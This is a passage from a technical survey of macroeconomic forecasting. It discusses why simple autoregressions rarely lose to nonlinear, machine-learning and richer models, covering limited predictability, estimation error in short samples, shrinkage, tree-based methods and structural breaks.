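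We therefore need data to tell whether autoregressions are close to the best possible forecast. Lee and colleagues tested five monthly series with data up to 1990. In their main test, they fitted an autoregression, then checked whether S-shaped functions of the past values helped explain the residuals. They rejected linearity for the US Treasury bill rate, money stock and personal income, but not for US unemployment or the dollar-yen exchange rate.

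### Nonlinearity that does not help a forecaster

Nonlinear models may not forecast better than linear ones, even when tests find nonlinearity in economic data. Francis Diebold and James Nason gave several reasons for this in their 1990 work on exchange rates. *Forecasting economic and financial time-series with non-linear models* (Clements, Franses and Swanson, 2003), a survey of nonlinear forecasting, discusses most of them.

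The nonlinearity may be in the variance. Suppose growth averages 2%, with surprises whose standard deviation is 1 point after a calm quarter and 3 points after a turbulent one. The past then helps predict the likely size of the forecast error, so a forecaster should give a range of about 0% to 4% after a calm quarter and −4% to 8% after a turbulent one. The best point forecast is 2% in both cases. Many tests of linearity respond to this kind of pattern, and Lee and colleagues stress that changing variance could explain their own rejections of linearity.

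Outliers and structural breaks can also make a test reject linearity. For example, a strike may cut industrial production by 5% in one month, and production may recover in the next. A threshold model fitted to these data may predict a rebound after every large fall, which would be a bad forecast at the start of a recession.

Finally, the nonlinearity may be real but too small to matter. Lee and colleagues use a test statistic equal to the number of observations times the share of the residual variance that the nonlinear terms explain. With two such terms, it has to exceed about 6 to be significant at the 5% level. Their US series have 379 observations, so the terms need to explain only 1.6% of the residual variance. Even if that relationship held perfectly in the future, it would reduce the typical forecast error by only 0.8%.

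A large nonlinearity can be useless too, as Michael Clements and Hans-Martin Krolzig showed for post-war US output growth. In the Markov-switching model that they analysed, average growth is high in expansions and low in recessions. The model's forecast h quarters ahead equals a linear forecast plus the term

(μ₂ − μ₁) × (λʰ − ρʰ) × d

where μ₂ − μ₁ is the difference in average growth between the two regimes, λ measures how persistent the regimes are, ρ measures how persistent other fluctuations in growth are, and d is how far the current probability of a recession is from its long-run average. Clements and Krolzig's estimates were 0.65 for λ and 0.64 for ρ. If growth is two percentage points lower in recessions, the extra term can change the forecast for next quarter by at most 0.02 points. Low growth fades at almost the same rate whether or not a recession caused it, so a linear equation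 already predicts about the right recovery. Regimes would need to be considerably more persistent than other fluctuations for the switching model to do much better.

In *Modeling Nonlinearity over the Business Cycle*, Granger, Teräsvirta and Anderson (1993) modelled US gross national product using an index of leading indicators. A test gave strong evidence against linearity (a p-value of 0.001). Their smooth transition model fitted the estimation sample better than the linear equation, with a typical error of 0.77 percentage points of quarterly growth against 0.85. Over the next 26 quarters it did worse, with an error of 1.09 points against 0.72.

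In the same chapter, Granger and colleagues also added squared and cubed terms to several linear equations and forecast the last 20 quarters of their data. In a weak linear equation, the best of these additions reduced the error from 0.76 to 0.55 points. But a better linear equation, which used the long-run relationship between output and the index, had an error of 0.55 without nonlinear terms and 0.54 with them. The nonlinear terms in the first equation had therefore mostly made up for a poor choice of linear equation.

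### Adding up firms and households

Economists have good reason to think individual behaviour is nonlinear. A firm may leave its price alone until costs have risen enough to justify a change, and a household replaces its car all at once. But macroeconomic series total or average millions of such decisions, and this can remove the nonlinearity.

Suppose each firm raises its price by 5% whenever its costs have risen 5% since its last increase. Suppose also that firms last raised their prices at different times, so that their cost increases since then are spread evenly between 0% and 5%. When all costs rise by 1%, a fifth of the firms reach the threshold and raise prices by 5%, so the average price rises by 1%. When costs rise by 2%, two-fifths of the firms raise prices and the average rises by 2%. The average price therefore rises in proportion to costs, even though each firm's price changes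 only in jumps of 5%.

Granger and Lee (1999), in *The effect of aggregation on nonlinearity*, examine the argument more formally. They start with N households, each following the nonlinear equation

yⱼ,ₜ = α·yⱼ,ₜ₋₂·εⱼ,ₜ₋₁ + εⱼ,ₜ

where the shock εⱼ,ₜ is the sum of a common shock eₜ, which hits every household, and an individual shock uⱼ,ₜ. Adding up over all households and writing Y for the total gives

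Yₜ = α·eₜ₋₁·Yₜ₋₂ + α·Σyⱼ,ₜ₋₂·uⱼ,ₜ₋₁ + N·eₜ + Σuⱼ,ₜ

If there is no common shock, the first and third terms disappear. The second still contains products, but it is almost unrelated to anything a forecaster could calculate from past totals, so there is little or no nonlinearity the forecaster can use. If there is a common shock, the first term remains. The variance of N·eₜ grows with the square of N, while the variance of the individual terms grows only with N, so in a large population the total follows nearly the same nonlinear equation as each household.

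Granger and Lee's simulations support this. In one, each unit's next value depends only on whether its latest value was positive or negative. With 200 observations on a single unit, a test at the 5% level detected the nonlinearity in 98% of samples. For the sum of 20 units with only individual shocks, the detection rate fell to 8%, little more than the 5% expected by chance. It was 78% when a common shock made up nine-tenths of the variance. Summing over time also hides nonlinearity. When they summed a single unit's values over four periods, the test detected it in 16% of samples.

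The result gives the aggregation argument only limited support. If a common shock makes up just 1% of the variance of each household's shock, it accounts for about 91% of the variance of the summed shocks for 1,000 households, and for practically all of it in a whole economy. Individual shocks cancel out, so most of what moves GDP or inflation must be common, and Granger and Lee find that nonlinearity survives when shocks are common. The price example avoids this problem only because its firms are at different distances from their thresholds. If they had all last changed their prices on the same day, a 4% rise in costs would have no effect and a 5% rise would move every price. Aggregation therefore explains linearity better in ordinary times than after a shock large enough to push most firms the same way.

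### How much a better forecast could gain

If little is predictable beyond what the autoregression captures, even a perfect model can't win by much. Suppose an autoregression explains 25% of the variance of a series, and the best possible forecast from the available data explains 30%. The remaining variance is 75% in one case and 70% in the other, so the lowest relative error that any rival can achieve is

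√(0.70/0.75) ≈ 0.966

A model that explains a fifth more of the variance than the autoregression reduces the typical error by only 3.4%. This also assumes that the forecaster knows the ideal model exactly, and estimating its extra coefficients would reduce the gain.

| Variance explained by the autoregression | Variance explained by the best possible forecast | Lowest possible relative error |
|---|---|---|
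| 25% | 30% | 0.966 |
| 25% | 40% | 0.894 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.949 |
| 90% | 95% | 0.707 |

Explaining an extra five percentage points of the variance matters far more when the autoregression already explains most of it, because those points are then a larger share of the unexplained variance. Gains are therefore likely to be small for output growth, where most of the variance is noise. For a very persistent series, a rival model may still have room to improve on the autoregression even when the autoregression explains a high share of the variance.

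The calculation also works in reverse. If an autoregression explains 25% of the variance, a rival with a relative error of 0.90 must explain about 39%. Claiming a 10% reduction in error here therefore means claiming to explain more than one and a half times as much of the variance as the autoregression does. However, the ceiling depends on the figure assumed for the best possible forecast, and nobody knows the true figure.

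### How policy can remove predictability

A central bank with an inflation target has a reason to make inflation hard to forecast. In a simple version of the argument,

inflation next year = target + z − r + u

where z is the inflationary pressure that the bank can foresee, r is the restraint that it imposes by raising interest rates, and u is news that arrives later. A bank that cares only about its target, and can foresee z, will set r equal to z. Inflation is then the target plus u, which nobody can predict.

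In the data, z and inflation would be uncorrelated, although z would push inflation up if the bank did nothing. Similarly, in a house with a good thermostat, the temperature outside does not predict the temperature inside. Even a correct, well-estimated Phillips curve could therefore be useless for forecasting. A nonlinear model would do no better if it used only information that the bank already had.

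The bank can make inflation much less predictable even if it offsets only part of the foreseeable movement. Suppose the foreseeable and unforeseeable parts would have equal variance if the bank did nothing, so that a good model could explain half the variance of inflation. If the bank offsets 70% of the foreseeable part, the variance of that part falls to 9% of its original value, and the model can then explain only 8% of the variance of inflation.

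This argument has limits. Interest rate changes take a year or more to have their full effect, so a central bank cannot offset pressures that appear suddenly, and inflation should remain somewhat predictable over the next few months. Many central banks also care about employment and will accept some foreseeable inflation to protect it. The argument is also not specific to autoregressions. If policy worked perfectly, the best forecast would be the target, and an autoregression would be useful only because it can approximate a constant.

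### What changed in the mid-1980s

The policy argument and the ceiling calculation are both reasons to look at a period when the economy changed. US output and inflation became much less volatile from the mid-1980s, a change economists call the Great Moderation. If better policy caused this, forecasts should have lost much of their advantage over naive methods.

Stock and Watson (2007), in *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?*, examined quarterly inflation with the model mentioned earlier that splits it into a trend τ and temporary noise η:

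πₜ = τₜ + ηₜ  
τₜ = τₜ₋₁ + εₜ

A shock η affects inflation for one quarter, while a shock ε changes the trend τ permanently. Stock and Watson found that the size of the trend shocks changed a lot over time but the size of the temporary shocks hardly changed. For GDP prices, the standard deviation of the trend shock was about 0.5 percentage points from the mid-1950s to around 1970, nearly 1.5 points from then until 1983, and less than 0.2 points by 2004.

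Inflation became easier to forecast after 1983, but it became harder to improve on a forecast from inflation's own past. The autoregression's error for inflation over the next four quarters fell from 1.89 percentage points in 1970–83 to 0.62 in 1984–2004. A Phillips curve with unemployment had a mean squared error 12% below the autoregression's in the first period and 48% above it in the second. Stock and Watson tried nine versions of the Phillips curve in both periods, with predictors such as capacity utilisation and building permits, and at that horizon all nine did worse relative to the autoregression in the second period than in the first.

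Their model helps to explain why. Temporary shocks to inflation largely average out over a year, so other variables improve a forecast of annual inflation mainly if they help to predict changes in the trend. Future trend shocks accounted for 79% of the model's expected squared error in four-quarter forecasts before 1984 and 37% afterwards, which left much less for unemployment or any other variable to explain.

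By this model's estimates, inflation's own past explains 7% of the variance of next quarter's change in inflation before 1984 and 30% afterwards. The share rose because most quarterly movements became noise, which a forecaster can expect to reverse. The model's best forecast is a weighted average of past inflation with geometrically declining weights, and the latest quarter's weight fell from about 0.7 to about 0.35. Predictability did fall, but relative to a benchmark that already averages out this noise, such as Atkeson and Ohanian's four-quarter average. In the later period, that average's mean squared error four quarters ahead was 11% lower than the autoregression's, so the autoregression was not the best simple linear forecast.

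D'Agostino, Giannone and Surico (2006), in *(Un)Predictability and Macroeconomic Stability*, found a similar change in many more variables. They forecast nine monthly US series with an autoregression, a factor model based on 131 series, and an average of 130 small models that each added one predictor to the autoregression. They re-estimated everything on the latest ten years of data. Their naive forecast was that inflation, unemployment and interest rates would stay roughly where they were, and that production, income and employment would grow at their recent average rate. The table gives the mean squared errors of forecasts 12 months ahead, relative to those of the naive forecast.

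| Series | AR, 1971–84 | AR, 1985–2002 | Factor model, 1971–84 | Factor model, 1985–2002 | Pooled forecast, 1971–84 | Pooled forecast, 1985–2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer price inflation | 0.87 | 1.22 | 0.44 | 1.32 | 0.64 | 1.16 |
| Industrial production | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 1.22 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Unemployment | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Personal income | 0.97 | 1.07 | 0.84 | 1.09 | 0.87 | 1.02 |

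The factor model lost most of its advantage, while the autoregression had little predictive power to begin with, except for inflation. D'Agostino and colleagues infer from this that the relationships between variables changed more than each variable's relationship with its own past. For example, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates had predicted output well, but this link broke down.

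Professional forecasters had the same experience. Before 1985, the Greenbook, which Federal Reserve staff prepare before policy meetings, and the Survey of Professional Forecasters both predicted output and inflation significantly more accurately than a random walk. For the period after that, D'Agostino and colleagues could not reject equal accuracy at any horizon beyond the current quarter. This is stronger evidence for the first explanation than the failure of another statistical model, because these forecasters could use any data and their own judgement.

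The table also shows that the explanation partly fails before 1985. The factor model's error in those years, measured relative to the autoregression rather than the naive forecast, was about 0.71 for inflation, 0.67 for industrial production and 0.75 for unemployment. These gains are very large for this literature. The autoregression missed a lot of predictable variation that a linear model with more variables could capture. The data therefore support the claim that predictability is mostly linear better than the claim that a series' own past contains most of it. The second claim describes the calmer decades after 1985 much better than the 1970s.

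It is less certain that good policy caused the change. In the simplest version of the luck explanation, all shocks shrank in the same proportion, so the errors of naive forecasts and of models would have fallen together and their ratios would have stayed the same. The ratios changed, which counts against that version. The loss of accuracy for consumer prices also grew with the horizon, as one would expect if policy needs time to work. Averaged over the three methods, the relative mean squared error rose by 5% at one month and by 118% at twelve. But for personal income it rose by 21% at one month and only 3% at twelve, so the pattern does not hold for every series.

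D'Agostino and colleagues also cite Luca Benati and Haroon Mumtaz, who found that British inflation became far less predictable after the country adopted an inflation target in 1992. That fits the policy argument, although inflation was becoming more stable in many other countries too.

Luck could still be the reason if the shocks that forecasters found easiest to predict shrank most. Stock and Watson call a change in monetary policy the obvious explanation for the smaller trend shocks, but they warn that obvious explanations can be wrong, and they did not test this one. They mention deeper financial markets and changes in the structure of the economy as alternatives. They also warn that inflation could change again. After inflation rose during the pandemic, the San Francisco Fed's *Untangling Persistent versus Transitory Shocks to Inflation* (2022) applied the same distinction between lasting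 and temporary shocks to the new data.

### Predictability that nobody has found

The main objection to this explanation is that predictability may exist even if economists have failed to find it. Diebold and Nason listed the possibility that nonlinearity is present and important, but that forecasters have used the wrong type of model to capture it. Economists have tried only a few families of the infinitely many nonlinear functions of past data.

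Simulations by Lee and colleagues show how easily a researcher can miss a strong nonlinear pattern and conclude that a linear equation is adequate. They generated samples of 200 observations from a threshold model in which the coefficient on the previous value was 0.9 when that value was small and −0.3 when it was large. Their neural network test detected the nonlinearity in about 80% of samples. Three other well-known tests detected it in only 4% to 7%, roughly as often as they would falsely detect nonlinearity in a linear series.

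*Has U.S. Inflation Really Become Harder to Forecast?* raises a related objection to Stock and Watson's results. The paper replaces the usual benchmark with a noncausal autoregression, in which inflation depends on its future values as well as its past ones, and finds little change in forecast accuracy since the mid-1980s. When the shocks are not normally distributed, such a model can give different forecasts from an ordinary autoregression with the same autocorrelations. The difference therefore comes from predictability that Wold's theorem does not cover.

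A test period can also be too uneventful to test a model fully. Granger and colleagues point out that the variable that switches their smooth transition model between regimes changed little late in their forecast period. A test cannot show the benefit of modelling two regimes if only one of them occurs. This is a fair point about their test, but it cannot explain why nonlinear models also did poorly in comparisons that included several recessions.

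Ramsey, in *If Nonlinear Models Cannot Forecast, What Use Are They?* (1996), calls the record of improvement from nonlinear models "at best meager" and argues that nobody can forecast a system that is open to outside influences, such as the economy. On this view, better methods would not help much, because the events that matter most come from outside what the models describe. That may be right about oil embargoes and pandemics, but it is too strong as a general claim. Economies were no less open to outside influences in the 1970s, and the factor model forecast them well.

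The objection is hard to settle because even the best possible forecast may be only slightly more accurate than the autoregression. In the example where the best possible forecast explains 30% of the variance and the autoregression explains 25%, the best forecast's mean squared error is 6.7% lower. If the differences in squared error vary as much as in the earlier Diebold-Mariano example, a forecaster would need about 220 independent forecasts, or 55 years of quarterly data, before an average gain of this size became significant at the 5% level. Even the best possible method could therefore fail to beat the autoregression convincingly in most of the samples that economists have used.

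## Second explanation: samples are too short to estimate richer models

A richer model can describe the economy correctly and still forecast worse than an autoregression, because the forecaster has to estimate its coefficients and most macroeconomic series have only a few hundred observations. On this view, useful nonlinear patterns and links between variables may well exist, but estimating them adds more error to the forecast than including them removes.

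If estimation error is the problem, the richer model should catch up as the sample grows, and techniques that reduce estimation error should help it even sooner. The first explanation, that little is left to predict, implies that a longer sample will not help it much.

### What each coefficient costs

Suppose a series is a constant plus unpredictable noise with variance σ², and the forecaster estimates the constant by averaging T observations. The forecast error combines the noise in the next value, with variance σ², and the error in the average, with variance σ²/T. The two are independent, so the expected squared error is σ²(1 + 1/T).

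Now add a predictor x with a mean of zero and a variance of v. Least squares estimates its slope with a variance of about σ²/(Tv). A mistake in the slope affects the forecast in proportion to x, and the average of x² is v, so the mistake adds σ²/(Tv) × v = σ²/T to the expected squared error. Each further predictor adds the same amount, because one can always rewrite a set of predictors as an equal number of uncorrelated ones without changing the forecast. For an equation with k coefficients,

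expected squared error ≈ σ² × (1 + k/T)

Ing and Wei (2005), in *Order selection for same-realization predictions in autoregressive processes*, proved a version of this for a series that depends on infinitely many of its own past values. The expected squared error of an autoregression with k lags, fitted to T observations, is then roughly the noise variance times (1 + k/T), plus an approximation error that falls as the forecaster adds lags. Earlier proofs of related results assumed that the forecaster estimates the coefficients on one series and predicts an independent copy of it. Ing and Wei showed that the formula also holds when both steps use the same series, as they do in practice, provided the series is stationary. For a random walk, the two settings give very different results.

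Least squares uses each coefficient to fit some of the noise, so the coefficients that raise the error out of sample also lower it within the sample. With k = 25 coefficients and T = 200 observations, the average squared residual is about 0.875σ², while the expected squared error of a new forecast is about 1.125σ². Akaike's final prediction error, a close relative of the AIC, corrects for this by multiplying the average squared residual by (T + k)/(T − k), which is 225/175 here and gives 1.125σ².

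The table applies the formula to an AR(4), which has 5 coefficients, and to a model with 25, about the size of the small neural network described earlier.

| Observations | Cost of 5 coefficients | Cost of 25 coefficients | Cut in noise variance the larger model needs to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 25% | 16% |
| 200 | 2.5% | 12.5% | 8.9% |
| 400 | 1.25% | 6.25% | 4.7% |
| 800 | 0.6% | 3.1% | 2.4% |

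With 200 observations, the larger model matches the autoregression's forecast accuracy if its noise variance is about 9% lower (1.025/1.125 = 0.911). Two hundred quarterly observations take 50 years to collect, and reaching 800 would take another 150 years.

The formula understates the effect of estimation error when k is a large share of T. With 25 coefficients, 100 observations and normally distributed predictors, estimation error raises the mean squared forecast error by about a third, not the quarter the formula gives. The increase is usually also larger for direct forecasts several quarters ahead, because their errors overlap and the sample contains fewer independent outcomes than observations.

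### When the true model loses

In the earlier example of a forecasting ceiling, an autoregression explained 25% of the variance of a series and the best possible forecast explained 30%. Suppose the best forecast requires 25 coefficients, and the forecaster knows the right equation but has to estimate it from 200 observations. The estimated equation's expected squared error is 0.70 × 1.125 ≈ 0.788, compared with 0.75 × 1.025 ≈ 0.769 for an AR(4), so its typical error is 1.2% larger. The two forecasts become equally accurate at 275 observations, or nearly 69 years of quarterly data.

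Clark and McCracken (2006), in *Combining Forecasts From Nested Models*, analyse this situation in general. In their simplest case, the larger model adds one predictor x with a true coefficient b. Leaving x out costs b²v, the variance that it explains, while including it costs σ²/T. The predictor is worth including only if the ratio of the two,

T × b²v/σ²

is above 1. With 200 observations, x has to explain more than 0.5% of the noise variance. They also cite simulations of their own in which inflation truly depends on the output gap (the distance of GDP from its sustainable level). A simple autoregression often forecast as well as the true equation or better.

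They propose averaging the two forecasts. The best weight on the smaller model is 1/(1 + r), where r is the ratio above, so when the two models are equally accurate, the best combination is a simple average. In the example with 25 coefficients, the ratio for the 20 extra coefficients together is about 0.71, and the best weight on the autoregression is 58%. The combined forecast's typical error is then about 1.4% below the autoregression's, even though the larger model alone does worse. Equal weights do almost exactly as well.

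Clark and McCracken found the same pattern in real data. The gains from averaging were often small but very consistent, and equal weights typically did at least as well as more complicated ones. This also helps explain why pooled forecasts did well in Stock and Watson's large comparison. It also means that an autoregression beating a larger model is weak evidence that the extra variables are irrelevant.

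### How shrinkage changes the count

Giving equal weight to the two forecasts halves the larger model's extra coefficients. This is a form of shrinkage, or pulling estimates towards zero or some other prior guess. Halving a coefficient also halves its random error, so the variance of that error falls to a quarter. Twenty halved coefficients therefore add only as much noise as five unhalved ones. But the forecast also loses a quarter of the variance that the extra predictors could have explained. Halving improves the forecast when the true effects are small relative to the noise in estimating them.

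*Machine learning advances for time series forecasting* (Masini, Medeiros and Mendes, 2021) surveys the main techniques. Ridge regression minimises the sum of squared residuals plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. The LASSO penalises the sum of their absolute values instead, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero and so also selects predictors. In both methods, a larger λ means more shrinkage. Both also have a Bayesian interpretation. Ridge, for example, gives the estimates of a forecaster whose prior belief about each coefficient is a normal distribution centred on zero.

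The Bayesian vector autoregression in the DSGE comparison uses shrinkage for the same reason. Each of its seven equations has 15 coefficients, and estimating them without shrinkage on a 20-year window would add nearly 19% to the expected squared error.

With shrinkage, the number of coefficients is a poor guide to estimation error. Goulet Coulombe's test of the LGB+ algorithm on US data includes two linear models, a factor model with 13 coefficients and no shrinkage, and a ridge regression on the whole panel of more than 200 series. The ridge regression uses several lags and moving averages of each series, so it has far more coefficients than observations. It was still more accurate than the factor model in 15 of 18 combinations of variable and horizon over 2007 to 2019.

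Its errors were still between 91% and 112% of the AR(4)'s. Shrinkage controlled the estimation error of a very large model, but the forecasts improved little on those of the AR(4), which has only five coefficients. This result fits the first explanation better than the second.

### Why straight lines are expensive for trees

*How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?* (2020) explains that a regression tree predicts group averages. It can therefore only approximate a straight line with a series of flat steps, and the forecaster has to estimate the height of each step.

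Suppose a straight line in one predictor explains half the variance of a series, the predictor's values are spread evenly over a range, and there are 200 observations. Estimating the line's two coefficients adds about 1% to the mean squared error. A tree with m equal steps misses 1/m² of the variance that the line explains, and estimating the steps adds a fraction of about m/200 to the error. With four steps, the tree misses 6% of that variance. With eight, it misses less than 2%, but the addition from estimation rises to 4%. The tree's mean squared error is lowest with seven or eight steps, where it is still almost 5% above the line's.

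The problem gets worse with more predictors. If two unrelated predictors matter equally, the linear equation needs one more coefficient, but the tree needs a separate group for each combination of steps. A tree of this kind does about best when it divides each predictor into four, which makes 16 groups, and its mean squared error is then 13% above that of the linear equation. Random forests and boosting smooth the steps, which reduces the extra error but doesn't eliminate it.

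Trees also cannot predict beyond the range of outcomes in their training data. Take the AR(1) from the first worked example, with a mean of 2 and a coefficient of 0.5, and suppose the series has never exceeded 6 but now jumps to 10. The autoregression predicts 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6. A tree might group the new value with past values between 5 and 6 and predict the average of what followed them, about 3.75. An advantage of this limit is that trees cannot produce the explosive forecasts that made Marcellino screen his nonlinear models.

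Goulet Coulombe (2020) points out in *The Macroeconomy as a Random Forest* that a forest may also use up its splits on the linear part of a relationship and have few left for the subtler nonlinear part. His solution is to fit a small linear equation in each group instead of an average. When that equation was an autoregression, the forest almost always forecast better than the ordinary autoregression. This suggests that usable nonlinear patterns exist, although the forest could also draw on a large panel of other series to form its groups.

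### Whether more data changes the ranking

If estimation error holds flexible methods back, their ranking should improve as the sample grows. Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2019) tested this in *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting*. They were responding to a 2018 study by Spyros Makridakis and colleagues, in which simple statistical methods beat machine learning on 1,045 monthly series. Those series had 118 observations on average and at most 144.

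Cerqueira and colleagues took 90 longer series from fields such as healthcare, physics and economics, and cut each to 1,000 observations. They compared five statistical methods, including exponential smoothing and automatically chosen autoregressions with moving-average terms, with five machine learning methods that used the last ten values as predictors. They fitted every method to the first 18 observations and forecast the 19th, then added that observation and repeated this to the end of the series. At each sample size they ranked the ten methods by accuracy and averaged the ranks over the 90 series.

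For forecasts one step ahead, the statistical methods ranked better with up to 144 observations, as in the earlier study. With more data, the machine learning methods ranked better. In forecasts of the next 18 values, the machine learning methods also improved with sample size, but with the weakest statistical method excluded, they only roughly matched the rest. The automatic autoregressive models had the best average rank on that task.

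This supports the second explanation, with two reservations. The first is that some of the methods labelled machine learning were partly or wholly linear, so the study does not show that purely nonlinear methods win with enough data. One of the five was a penalised linear regression on ten lags, which is an autoregression with shrinkage. The most accurate method one step ahead was a rule-based variant of the model tree, a kind of tree that contains linear equations.

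The other reservation is that 144 observations cannot be a general threshold. Monthly US series that begin in 1959 passed that mark in 1971, yet the neural networks in Stock and Watson's comparison still forecast less accurately than autoregressions on data running to 1996. A thousand readings from a physical process with little noise may contain far more usable information than a thousand months of inflation. The formula implies the same thing, because extra coefficients improve forecasts only if they reduce the noise variance enough to offset the estimation error they add.

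### Letting trees and straight lines compete

LGB+ is the modified form of boosting mentioned earlier, in which trees compete with straight lines. In full, it starts by predicting the average outcome for every quarter, then repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random subsample of the quarters and calculate the current prediction errors on it.
2. Fit a small tree to those errors.
3. From a random selection of predictors, find the one most correlated with the errors, and fit a straight line to the errors using that predictor alone.
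4. Add a small fraction of the tree's prediction to the current forecast, and separately do the same with the line's.
5. Compare the two new forecasts on the quarters left out of the subsample, and keep the better one.

Testing on the omitted quarters matters because a tree is more flexible than a line and would usually fit the subsample better even if it captured only noise. The small steps shrink the linear part of the model, since a long series of small one-variable updates, each using the most correlated predictor, gives nearly the same result as the LASSO. Goulet Coulombe averages several runs to reduce the effect of the random draws, and then rescales the forecasts, because so much shrinkage can leave them too close to the mean.

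A second version of the algorithm adds a fixed number of trees, then one linear update, and repeats. The first version instead chooses between a tree and a linear update by comparing them on the omitted quarters. With about 250 quarters of data, few are omitted, so chance can decide which update is chosen.

Goulet Coulombe first tried both versions on artificial data from eight processes, ranging from purely linear to rapidly oscillating. Each process had six predictors, and the results are averages over ten repetitions. The table gives the share of the variance in new data that each method explained when the noise had twice the variance of the signal. Even a perfect forecast would explain only 0.33 in that case. The LGB+ results are for the competition version.

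| Process | Least squares, 250 obs. | Random forest, 250 obs. | LGB+, 250 obs. | Least squares, 1,000 obs. | Random forest, 1,000 obs. | LGB+, 1,000 obs. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Product and logarithm | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Linear and nonlinear mixture | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Friedman's test function | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
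| Sine and logarithm | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Single smooth peak | −0.02 | 0.19 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Steps and U-shapes | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Rapid oscillation | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

The second, third and fourth rows illustrate the second explanation. These processes are nonlinear but have a substantial linear component. With 250 observations, least squares explained slightly more than either of the other methods, although its equation was wrong. With 1,000, LGB+ matched or beat least squares. Goulet Coulombe writes that LGB+ beats least squares on the mixture even in small, noisy samples, but in these figures it does so only when the signal is at least as strong as the noise.

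In the last four rows, where there was little linear structure to find, the random forest was already ahead with 250 observations. Short samples can therefore hide a nonlinear pattern that adds a little to a linear one, but they are much less likely to hide a strong nonlinear pattern that stands alone. If macroeconomic series contained many strong patterns of that kind, forests should already have beaten autoregressions. However, the artificial data are easier than real data in some respects, because they have only six predictors and the relationships never change.

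### Results for US data

Goulet Coulombe then forecast six US variables from the second quarter of 2007 to the end of 2019, with estimation samples starting in 1961. The table gives errors for forecasts one quarter ahead, relative to those of an AR(4).

| Variable | Random forest | Boosted trees only | LGB+, competition | LGB+, alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
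| GDP growth | 0.93 | 1.02 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Industrial production | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.88 |
| Housing starts | 1.02 | 1.08 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Inflation | 0.96 | 1.06 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Term spread | 0.96 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.00 |

The largest gains were for unemployment, where errors were 33% lower than the autoregression's, and industrial production, where they were 12% lower. The gain for industrial production appeared only in the alternating version; the competition version did no better than the autoregression. In both cases, most of the improvement came through the linear part. Goulet Coulombe measured this by shuffling each variable's values in one part of the model at a time and seeing how much the forecasts worsened. Industrial production's own past values were by far its most important predictor, and they worked almost entirely through the linear part. Unemployment's past values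 also mattered through the trees, which fits its tendency to rise quickly in recessions and fall slowly afterwards.

Comparing boosted trees with and without linear updates gives the most direct measure of how much accuracy the trees lost by having to approximate linear relationships. One quarter ahead, the version that alternated trees with linear updates was more accurate than trees alone for all six variables. Part of its advantage over the autoregression, though, came from other series that an AR(4) doesn't use. New claims for unemployment benefits almost mechanically precede a rise in measured unemployment, and building permits precede housing starts.

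The benefit of linear updates also shrank at longer horizons. Four quarters ahead, the competition version was less accurate than trees alone for all six variables, although Goulet Coulombe writes that the hybrid consistently outperforms boosted trees. With only 51 quarters, even the large gains are uncertain. The Diebold-Mariano statistic was 1.86 for the competition version's unemployment forecasts, which is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. It was 1.61 for the alternating version's industrial production forecasts, just short of significance at that level. The random forest's gain for unemployment was smaller but had a statistic of 2.53, because it was steadier over time.

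After the pandemic, the linear part made forecasts of several measures of real activity worse. Some series that had predicted downturns, such as the production of nondurable materials, pointed to a recession after interest rates rose in 2022, but no recession came. From 2022 to early 2025, the alternating version's error for industrial production was 69% above the autoregression's, and both versions did about 40% worse than the autoregression for unemployment. These figures cover only 13 quarters, and ratios from such an unusual period can mislead. Linear updates were also not always the cause, since trees alone did even worse for unemployment.

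Estimation error cannot explain this reversal. By 2022, the models had about 235 usable quarters for estimation, compared with 184 at the start of the earlier test, so estimating each coefficient should have added less error to the forecasts than before.

Short samples also cannot explain all the failures before the pandemic. With 184 quarters of data, estimating the factor model's 13 coefficients should have made its typical error only about 2% larger than the AR(4)'s, even if the factors were useless. One quarter ahead, its error was 19% larger for inflation and 43% larger for housing starts. Gaps this large suggest that the relationships had changed between the years used for estimation and the years forecast.

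## Third explanation: the economy changes and simple models suffer less

When the economy changes, a richer model can forecast badly even if it fits past data well and its coefficients are precisely estimated. An autoregression relies on fewer relationships, so fewer can go out of date.

Clements and Hendry (2010) set out the best-known version of this argument in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*. They call unforeseen location shifts (lasting changes in a variable's average level) "the key culprit" when forecasts turn out much worse than expected.

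### Why shifts in the mean do the most damage

*An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) distinguishes a poor model from a forecast failure, in which errors are much larger than the model's past fit would suggest. Leaving out a relevant variable makes a model poor, but the constant picks up that variable's average effect. As long as the economy stays the same, the forecasts are right on average and their errors are about as large as in the past.

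A change in a slope coefficient also does limited harm if the mean stays the same. Suppose a series follows an AR(1) with a mean of 2 and shocks with a variance of 1, and its coefficient rises from 0.5 to 0.8. A forecaster who still uses 0.5 makes an extra error of 0.3 times the latest deviation from the mean. These extra errors average zero and raise the mean squared error by 25%. If the coefficient instead stays at 0.5 and the mean moves from 2 to 6, forecasts from the old equation are too low by 2 on average, and the mean squared error rises from 1 to 5. Even someone who knew the exact equation for the past would make these errors, so fitting past data well does not prevent them.

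In practice, a change in the slope rarely leaves the mean unchanged. If the slope rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while the constant stays at 1, the mean rises from 2 to 5, which is a location shift.

### What each method does after a shift

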